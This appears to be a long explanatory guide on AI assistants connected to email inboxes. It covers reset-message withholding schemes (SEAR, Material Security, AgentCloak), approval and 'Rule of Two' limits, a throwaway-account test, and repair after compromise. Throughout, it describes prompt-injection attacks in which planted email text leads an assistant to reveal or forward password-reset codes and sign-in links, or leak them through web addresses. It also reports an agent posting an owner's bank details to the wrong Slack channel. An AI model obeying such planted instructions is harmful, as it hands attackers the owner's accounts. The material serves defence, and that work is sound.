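Google's and Microsoft's mail scopes don't limit an assistant to chosen folders, so that takes a separate program, such as ryanfren's *AgentCloak*, which sits between the mailbox and the assistant and passes on only messages from allowed folders. Its documentation gives "INBOX only" as an example. That setting hides the archive and any old passwords in it, but the assistant can still read new password-reset messages because they arrive in the inbox. Allowing only a dedicated folder, filled by narrow mail rules,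 gives better protection. Whoever runs the AgentCloak server also holds the mailbox credentials, so anyone using the hosted version gives them to its operator.

### Drafts without sending

How firmly an owner can prevent an assistant from sending mail depends on the mail provider. AgentCloak can create Gmail drafts but has no tool for sending them, although the Gmail permission it uses would allow sending.

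Microsoft has a separate permission for sending mail, which allows a firmer limit. According to OpenAI, an administrator can leave out that permission when requesting Outlook access for ChatGPT, and Microsoft would then refuse any attempt by ChatGPT to send. The administrator has to do this in ChatGPT first, because Microsoft's confirmation screen only lets them accept or reject the whole request.

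Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a connector for Proton Mail whose developer removed risky tools instead of guarding them, so a planted instruction can't make an assistant use them.

### Secure Email Account Recovery

Another approach leaves ordinary mail readable and holds back only the reset messages. Li and colleagues proposed a scheme called Secure Email Account Recovery (SEAR), in which the mail provider recognises a reset message and asks for further proof of identity before showing the link or code.

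The mail provider must already have a second way to check who the user is, such as a phone number. Services and mail providers must also agree on a label for reset messages. Li and colleagues chose an extra header line, "Recover: 1", and combined it with DKIM, a signature that lets a mail provider check which domain a message came from. Without that check, a scammer could put this label on a fake reset message, and the user might trust it because the provider had protected it.

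With *T* for the original link or code and *T*′ for a replacement link, a reset works like this:

1. The user requests a reset from the service.
2. The service emails *T*, with the label and a signature.
3. The mail provider checks both, stores *T* on its own server and puts *T*′ in the message instead.
4. The user's mail program downloads the altered message.
5. The user opens *T*′ and supplies the second proof.
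6. The provider shows *T*, and the user completes the reset as usual.

The replacement is necessary because ordinary mail programs download whole messages and cannot ask for another proof before displaying one.

Li and colleagues built a prototype on Postfix, a widely used mail server. They sent 10,000 reset messages through it and 10,000 ordinary messages through an unmodified server. The reset messages took 8.1 percent more processor time at the stage the researchers had changed. Each replacement link needed 32 bytes of storage, about 1.2 percent of the average email size in a public archive from the energy company Enron. In seven of the researchers' own mail accounts, only 0.3 to 0.5 percent of messages were resets, so the total overhead would be tiny.

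They also ran the design through AVISPA, a program that searches security protocols for flaws. It found no way for an intruder who had the mailbox password but not the second proof to obtain *T*. The prototype didn't include the second proof, which the researchers considered a mature technology. None of these tests measured how many users would get stuck at the second proof.

The main obstacle is adoption, because the reset message arrives in the normal way unless both the service and the mail provider take part. Companies can therefore join one at a time, but the first to join gain little.

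### Would this work against an assistant?

Li and colleagues designed SEAR for cases where a mailbox password has been stolen and didn't test it with assistants, so what follows is inference. SEAR seems to suit connectors well because the provider removes *T* before delivery. An assistant with full reading permission would find only *T*′, so a planted instruction could not make it reveal the code.

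The second proof must also be out of the assistant's reach. A texted code would not be enough if the assistant works on a computer that displays the owner's text messages. An assistant that shares the owner's browser might read *T* from the screen after the owner unlocks it. An attacker could also get the assistant to ask the owner to unlock a message, as if this were part of an ordinary task.

### Companies that withhold reset messages

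No large mail provider appears to offer this protection for personal mailboxes. Material Security sells a similar security product to organisations that use Google Workspace or Microsoft 365. The company's *Password Reset Protection* explains that the product intercepts reset messages and releases them after a further check, such as a request the employee approves in an app. Setting it up requires an administrator account, according to the company's *Enable Email Identity Protection*, so the owner of a private Gmail account can't use it.

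The product is older than the current assistants. Okta's *Material Security* (2021) presented it as protection for services outside a company's single sign-on system. Material Security now also markets it as a way to keep resets and sign-in links from AI agents. This sales claim is plausible because an assistant can't read a message that isn't in the mailbox. But after an employee unlocks a message, Material returns the original to the mailbox. A connected assistant could then read any code in it, which might still work if the employee hadn't used it yet.

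Meta took the same approach with its assistant Muse. According to 凤凰网, Meta said at launch that the mail connector filtered out one-time codes, password reset links and sign-in links so that Muse could not use them to enter other accounts. The filter applies to the connector, so it would presumably not help if an assistant opened the same mailbox in a logged-in browser.

OpenAI and xAI, by contrast, let their assistants read login codes in a connected mailbox. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer. On 8 November 2026, according to 凤凰网, an OpenAI employee announced that a dot could now use login codes sent to a connected mailbox. The user can allow this once or always. One user asked whether "always" could apply to a single website and account instead of every login. xAI's Grok Bot could already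 read login codes in a connected Gmail or Outlook mailbox.

A login page often stops an assistant halfway through a task. A password manager can solve much of this problem without exposing password-reset messages to the assistant. Muse can have the password manager 1Password fill in a saved username, password and one-time code without seeing them. OpenAI gave dots a similar ability on 2 December, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The assistant can still misuse the account after logging in, but it can't use this method to reset the owner's other passwords.

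### Where withholding breaks down

SEAR doesn't protect a message without the label. Material and AgentCloak avoid this problem by recognising reset messages themselves, but they can miss some. Material Security's *Unlock Messages for End Users* says resets from a provider Material doesn't yet cover may reach the inbox without a check. Material is unlikely to cover a small clinic's booking page, for example.

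AgentCloak uses 34 subject patterns to look for security messages, along with 13 patterns for sensitive senders. Such matching can go wrong. Sample code from Nylas, a company that makes email tools for developers, is meant to help an agent find login codes by checking the sender's domain and whether the subject contains "code", "verif", "one-time" or "passcode". A filter that relied on the same words would miss a message with the subject "Sign in to your account", which contains none of them, and block an advertisement with the subject "Your discount code".

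A code in the subject line would also get past Li and colleagues' prototype, which replaces only the body. A mail provider adopting SEAR would need to hide the subject too. AgentCloak and Material avoid the problem by withholding the whole message.

Sign-in links need the same protection as resets, but SEAR's label covers only recovery mail. Li and colleagues suggest extending the scheme to other sensitive mail. Material Security's *The Inbox is a Master Key. Material Secures It Like One* (2026) describes how an attacker used sign-in links in a May 2026 breach of Composio, a company that connects AI agents to other services. The attacker had an OAuth token for one employee's Gmail, read the links as they arrived, and used them to enter an internal monitoring tool. The attack then exposed roughly 5,241 API keys and 5,001 tokens for GitHub, the code-hosting service. The attacker didn't have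 to trick an assistant, because a token of the kind that connectors use was enough to read the mail.

Protecting sign-in links takes more effort from users than protecting password resets, because someone who logs in by email every morning would face the extra check each time.

Withholding reset messages can also lock people out of their accounts. Under Material's instructions, if an employee needs a password reset but can't pass the check to see the message, an administrator can temporarily waive the check, or copy the link or code from Material's log and send it to the employee. The administrator can therefore reset employees' passwords. If the administrator sends the code by ordinary email, it may end up in the mailbox that the assistant reads.

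### Approval before sending

*Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks* (Egbon, 2026) advises against letting Claude send mail without approval. Approval works when the owner checks the recipient and reads the text, but someone who has approved hundreds of harmless drafts is likely to read the next one less carefully.

Some products make it easy to approve actions without reading them. In *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, Google tells users to review each planned task, but the product also has a "Confirm all" button. Google warns that users may not be able to stop a mistake if a scheduled task runs while they are offline. Other products are replacing people's approval with automated checks. Willison notes that Anthropic has made these checks the default for several paid plans in Claude Code, its programming assistant.

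Owners would probably pay more attention to prompts if they saw fewer of them. An assistant could send routine replies to people the owner already writes to, and ask first when a draft is going to a new address or includes a link or number copied from another message. Considus uses a related rule, refusing some recipients based on where the assistant found the address.

### Keeping mail away from the open web

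Approving outgoing email doesn't stop an assistant from leaking a code through a web address or a public comment, which is how stolen text got out in most of the demonstrated attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. His example is an email that tells an assistant to forward its user's password reset messages and then delete them. He argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding having all three together.

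Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Until they can reliably detect prompt injection, an assistant working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

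Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions that change something without sending information to an attacker, such as setting a new password in a browser.

A mailbox normally gives an assistant both untrusted content and private data, so the practical choice is to limit its ability to change things or communicate externally. For an email assistant, Meta suggests allowing messages only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Web access needs a limit too, and for a travel assistant, Meta suggests blocking web addresses that the assistant has made up itself.

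Meta also considers letting the email assistant read only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This would keep out most password-reset messages, which come from companies, but also receipts, bookings and most work mail. Someone who hijacked a friend's account could still send the assistant instructions.

An owner can apply the rule by using one session for mail and another for web research. Meta counts a new session as a fresh start if its context, the text the model works from, is empty at the beginning. But some products carry information between sessions. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's Memory feature may use information from connected Google apps to personalise later answers, so an owner who wants to keep mail and browsing apart should turn it off.

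An agent may also be able to use accounts that its owner connected to a different agent. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, describes Shane Mac, a software executive who gave a personal agent read-only access to his bank accounts. He asked it to report to a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". The agent instead posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in his company's "Exec-team" channel on Slack. He had connected Slack to a different agent, but all his agents used the same connections. Vulners' *GHSA-GQQJ-85QM-8QHF Paperclip* describes another case, in which a user reported that a tool called Paperclip could send email through a Gmail account they had connected only to ChatGPT.

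Willison later objected, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), that Meta's rule wrongly treats the combination of A and C as safe. An assistant that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. For example, one with its own address might send spam in its owner's name. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes like the one that happened to Mac.

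### Access for a limited time

A connector may keep working for months after the task it was set up for is finished. Disconnecting the mailbox as soon as the task is done gives an outsider less chance to intercept a security code before it expires.

Suppose an owner connects an assistant for one hour a week, and an outsider who doesn't know which hour requests a password reset at a random time. If the reset code is valid for ten minutes, it will overlap with the connection if the outsider requests it during that hour or the ten minutes before. That is 70 of the week's 10,080 minutes, or 0.7 percent. For a reset link that is valid for 24 hours, it is 25 of 168 hours, or 15 percent. But planted text can stay in the inbox until the next connection, and an assistant with a browser can request the reset itself.

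Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from monitoring the mailbox, but OpenAI says this doesn't delete existing chats or saved memories. The owner has to remove those separately.

Google says Gemini Agent may use Gmail in its browser even after the owner disconnects the Gmail app from Gemini. The agent also saves cookies that keep websites logged in for later sessions, until the owner deletes them under "Remote browser data" or Google does. Similarly, a dot stays signed in to a website until the session expires or the user clears its cookies, according to Xcelcor. Approving one login can therefore give an assistant access for much longer than the task requires.

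### Testing an assistant with a throwaway account

An owner can find out what an assistant does with a reset message by using an account that doesn't matter:

1. Open an account on a website that resets passwords by email. Register it to the mailbox the assistant reads, and don't store anything valuable in it.
2. Request a reset from a private browser window, and leave the message unopened.
3. Ask the assistant to summarise new mail, and record whether it mentions the message.
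4. Ask for the code or link, and record whether the assistant reports it.
5. If the assistant has a browser, ask it to fetch something from the account without mentioning the password. Record whether it stops to ask, uses an emailed code or resets the password.
6. Repeat the test in new conversations, with other websites, and with a sign-in link and a code in the subject line.
7. Delete the account and the conversations, which may contain codes.

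If the assistant won't give the code, the owner should ask for another detail from the message, such as when the code expires. An assistant that answers correctly can read at least part of the message and may be able to read the code too. A planted instruction might then get the assistant to reveal the code. If the assistant says there is no such message, a filter may have removed the message or the search may have failed. OpenAI suggests searching for missing Outlook mail using a narrow date range and a distinctive sender or subject.

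A single leaked code proves that the assistant can reveal codes, but a single pass is only weak evidence that it won't, because, as Willison points out, these systems don't behave exactly the same way every time. Even 20 passes in a row can't rule out a fairly high failure rate, since an assistant that fails 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 independent runs.

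The owner's polite request is also an easier test to pass than an attacker's carefully worded email. A pass applies only to the messages, tools and settings tested, and a product update can change the result. 凤凰网 describes a user whose dot, in late September 2026, had access to their mailbox but would not read or enter an emailed login code. OpenAI had added that ability by 8 November. An owner should therefore repeat the test after updates and whenever they connect a new tool.

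## What to do after an inbox has been exposed

The owner can deal with a few leaked messages one at a time, but has more to repair if someone could keep reading the mailbox, because that puts at risk every account that can be opened through it.

The owner doesn't need to do anything about a leaked code that they have already used or that expired unused. If a reset link might still work, the owner can open it and set a new password, which invalidates the link at sites that follow OWASP's advice. If someone else used the code first, they may still be logged in to that account after the code expires. The owner then has to log every device out of the account and check its settings. Old passwords and backup codes in leaked mail may also still work, so the owner should replace them.

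The two published takeover demonstrations would have required different repairs. In the Comet test, one login code leaked, so a real victim would have had to repair the Perplexity account and stop the assistant from leaking another code. Zenity's program watched the inbox for new messages, so a victim would have had to repair the mailbox and every account it opens. An owner who can't tell which kind of exposure happened should assume the attacker still has access.

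### The order of repair

An intruder who still has one way in can undo later repairs, so the owner should do the first four steps in one sitting:

1. Regain the mailbox from a clean device and set a new password. Malware on the old device could record the new password, which is presumably why Microsoft tells users to run a full virus scan before changing it.
2. End all open sessions. A browser that is already logged in may not need the new password.
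3. Disconnect programs and assistants, and delete app passwords, the separate passwords that some older mail programs use.
4. Remove anything the intruder added, such as forwarding addresses, filters, recovery addresses, login devices or people with access to the mailbox.
5. Secure the accounts that the mailbox opens, beginning with those that open others.

If the exposure came through an assistant, the owner should disconnect the assistant from the inbox before step 1. Otherwise it could read the security messages sent during the repair.

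The owner should secure the mailbox before the other accounts because those accounts send their recovery messages to it. But if the intruder got in through the mailbox's recovery address, the owner has to secure that second mailbox first. An administrator can help with a work mailbox. Microsoft's *Responding to a compromised email account* recommends disabling the account until the investigation is over, and warns against emailing the new password to the user.

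In *Identify and Remove Suspicious Email Forwarding Rules* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA tells administrators to block logins, reset the password and cancel access tokens before removing forwarding rules, because an intruder who still has access can create the rules again. It also tells them to write down the forwarding address before deleting it, since the address may help identify where the mail went.

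For step 5, Google tells users to immediately change their passwords at every site that contacts them through the exposed address. That could mean hundreds of sites, so a list of dependent accounts made in advance saves time. In the eleven-account example, the owner would start with the domain registrar, then the work mailbox, then payroll. At each account, they should also end open sessions and check the recovery address, because the intruder may have replaced it.

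If the old password for another account still works, logging in and changing it on the settings page is safer than requesting a reset by email, because an intruder may still be able to read the exposed mailbox for a while. Microsoft says that signing out of a personal account everywhere can take up to 24 hours, and someone with an open session could read a reset message in that time.

### What a new mailbox password leaves in place

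*Mitigating the impact of incidents in M365*, from New Zealand's computer emergency team, CERT NZ, describes how an attacker can keep receiving mail after a password change. The attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password, logs in to the mailbox and creates a rule that forwards incoming messages. After the organisation resets the password, the attacker can no longer log in or send mail from the account, but the rule still forwards everything the employee receives. That includes password reset messages, which the attacker can use to reset passwords on the employee's other accounts.

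Changing a password affects existing sessions differently at Google and Microsoft. Google signs the user out everywhere except on devices used to confirm logins, some devices with connected third-party apps, and some home devices. An intruder who had registered their own phone to confirm logins might therefore stay logged in. With a Microsoft account, ending sessions is a separate step. NCSC-FI, Finland's cyber security centre, tells Microsoft 365 users to choose "Sign out everywhere" after changing the password.

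The effect of a password change varies even more for connected programs. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that a new password cancels the tokens of programs with permission to read mail, which would normally include an assistant's Gmail connector. But programs built with Google's Apps Script keep their access, and a mail program that is already connected may keep working for about an hour. If the owner changes the password on an Android device, that device keeps syncing.

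Changing a Google password disconnects only programs that have permission to access mail. Programs with access only to files, photos, contacts or the calendar stay connected, according to Notebookcheck's *Your new Google password does not lock out the old apps*. An assistant that uses separate connections for Gmail and Google Drive could therefore lose access to the mail but keep access to the files.

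A program that can read a Microsoft mailbox may stay connected after the password is changed. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* says that when a user at an organisation has been tricked into approving a malicious program, resetting the password or requiring a second factor doesn't stop it, and someone has to remove its permission. Proofpoint's *Beyond credentials* describes a real case in which an intruder's program kept its permission to read a mailbox after a password change about four days into the attack.

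| Way in | After a new Google password | After a new Microsoft password | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open session | Ends, with the exceptions above | May continue | Signing out everywhere |
| Program that reads mail | Loses access, with the exceptions above | Can keep access on work accounts | Removing the program's permission |
| Program that reads only files or the calendar | Keeps access | Can keep access on work accounts | Removing the program's permission |
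| App password | Google's help pages disagree | Still works on work accounts | Deleting it |
| Forwarding rule or filter | Stays | Stays | Deleting it |
| Added recovery address or second factor | Stays | Stays | Deleting it |

Google's page on token revocation says a password change doesn't affect app passwords, but Google's *Sign in with app passwords* says Google revokes them when the password changes. Deleting them by hand revokes them whichever page is right.

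Removing a program stops only its future access. Google warns that the company behind the program may keep data it has already received, so the owner may have to ask the company to delete that data. The owner also has to stop sharing any files that the intruder shared with an outside account.

### What intruders do, and how quickly

The best-known measurements are more than a decade old. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) studied people who broke into Google accounts by hand, mostly to make money from what they found. In November 2012 the researchers entered 200 fake logins on 200 phishing pages, which imitate a real login page to collect passwords. Intruders tried 20 percent of the accounts within 30 minutes and half within seven hours.

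In real break-ins, intruders spent an average of three minutes deciding whether an account was worth exploiting. They searched the mail, mainly for financial terms such as "wire transfer", and looked through folders and contacts. If the account seemed promising, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes on it.

In a sample of 5,000 accounts that owners eventually recovered, 22 percent of the owners began recovery within an hour of Google's systems flagging the break-in, and half began within 13 hours. Intruders may have had access for longer than these times, because they could have entered before the break-in was flagged. The sample also leaves out owners who never got their accounts back.

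Owners who had set up a recovery phone number or second email address beforehand were much more likely to get back into their accounts. In February 2013, recovery by text message succeeded 81 percent of the time, and recovery through a second email address succeeded 75 percent of the time. Owners with neither option regained access only 14 percent of the time.

Fortra's *What happens to email accounts once credentials are compromised?* (2021) reports a similar pace in a later test, in which researchers at the email security company Agari also planted fake logins on phishing pages. Intruders got into 23 percent of the accounts almost immediately, probably with automated tools, and had entered half of all the accounts by hand within 12 hours.

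Bursztein and colleagues provide little evidence about intruders using one account to take over others. Only 0.6 percent of the intruders' searches were for "password", compared with 14.4 percent for "wire transfer". They suggested that few intruders look for other accounts' passwords because most websites email reset links rather than passwords. Intruders commonly wrote to the owner's contacts, claiming to have been robbed abroad and asking for money. People in the victims' contact lists were 36 times as likely as other users to have their own accounts hijacked over the next 60 days, so an owner should warn their contacts.

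In a sample from November 2012, intruders set up forwarding in 15 percent of cases to keep replies away from the owner. In 26 percent, they changed the reply address so that answers went to a lookalike account. Intruders change their tactics as defences change. In October 2011, intruders who changed the password also deleted the owner's mail in 46 percent of cases. Google then made deleted mail easier to restore, and a year later the figure was 1.6 percent.

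Malicious mailbox rules are still common. Proofpoint's *Mailbox rules in O365* reports that about 10 percent of the accounts compromised in the last quarter of 2025 had malicious rules soon after the break-in. Fortra reports that in the fastest cases the rule appeared within five seconds. The 10 percent figure covers only Microsoft 365 and includes rules of any kind, not just forwarding, so it doesn't show that forwarding has become rarer since 2012.

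### Signs of misuse

The owner should search the whole mailbox, including the trash, archive and spam folders, for:

- password reset messages, sign-in links and codes that nobody requested;
- notices of new logins, or of a changed password or recovery address;
- sent messages the owner didn't write, and replies to them;
- welcome messages from services the owner never joined.

Intruders also move messages to folders that people rarely open. Microsoft's repair guide lists rules that move messages to "Notes" or "RSS Subscriptions" as a warning sign. According to CISA, some rules don't appear in Outlook, and an administrator needs other tools to find them.

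An unrequested reset code is weak evidence of a break-in, because anyone who knows the email address can start a reset. The evidence is stronger if someone else has opened or deleted the message, or if the account has since changed.

A missing warning proves even less when it would have gone to the exposed mailbox. Honan's attackers moved Apple's reset message to the trash. SC Media reports that within seconds of getting in, intruders can set up rules that automatically delete or bury security alerts and reset emails.

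Many services don't notify the owner of a reset, including 45 of the 109 websites where Krause and colleagues examined one. If an intruder hid half of the notices that the other 64 send, which is only a guess, the owner would see nothing after 77 of 109 resets, or 71 percent. Someone who thought a reset was 50 percent likely should therefore lower that estimate only to about 41 percent after finding no notice.

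An inbox that receives no mail is suspicious. In attacks on energy companies that Microsoft investigated, the intruder created a rule that deleted all incoming mail, then sent more than 600 phishing messages from one mailbox. When recipients wrote back to ask whether a message was genuine, the intruder replied, possibly to say that it was, and deleted the exchange. Contacts should therefore check a strange message by phone rather than by email.

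Records outside the mailbox are better evidence than those inside it, because someone who can only read and delete mail can't alter them. They include the provider's list of logged-in devices, the login history at each important service, and warnings sent by text message. These records can still be late or incomplete. Microsoft says that a newly approved program can take up to 24 hours to appear in an organisation's audit log, so the owner or administrator should check again the next day.

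### If an assistant had access

The owner should save the assistant's conversations and action log before deleting anything, because they may be the only record of what it did. The owner should then check whether the assistant searched for codes or reset messages, visited login pages, created filters, or put text from the mail into web addresses or public comments. The owner should also check sent mail, though it can look normal if the stolen text left by another route.

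The log may be incomplete as well. After an attack like Zenity's, Claude's own record might show only that it started the planted program.

The assistant may have opened accounts in the owner's name. The owner can find them by looking for welcome and confirmation messages, then either close them or change their passwords and add a second factor. If the assistant has its own browser, the owner should also clear its cookies and end its sessions on each website.

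The assistant's account needs to be secured in the same way as any other account that gives access to others. Its connections to other services may not appear in the mail provider's settings. Notebookcheck notes that apps connected to Google's Gemini are listed separately from the programs connected to a Google account, so clearing one list does not clear the other.

Before reconnecting the mailbox to the assistant, the owner should find and delete the message that carried the planted instructions. Otherwise the assistant may read it again the next time it summarises the mail.

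### How much help websites give

Markert, Adhikari and Das (2023), in *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites*, checked what 158 websites tell users whose accounts have been broken into. The sites came from lists of the most popular ones in 30 countries. They looked for 31 kinds of advice, from how to notice a break-in to how to prevent the next one.

Sites most often gave advice on getting back into an account. On average, 69 to 77 percent gave each kind of recovery advice, depending on the group of countries. Fewer sites, 42 to 52 percent, gave advice on removing an intruder. Only about 27 percent let users sign out everywhere, and 33 percent let them end individual sessions.

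Between 17 and 26 percent of the sites told users to check related accounts. A person who follows a typical site's instructions could therefore repair that one account without checking the mailbox used to get into it, or the other accounts that mailbox can open.

The study measured what websites explain, but some do more than their help pages describe, such as ending old sessions automatically after a password change. An account owner can test this by logging in from two browsers, changing the password in one and reloading the page in the other. If the second browser is still logged in, an intruder may be too, and the owner will need to find another way to end the session or ask the company's support staff to do it.
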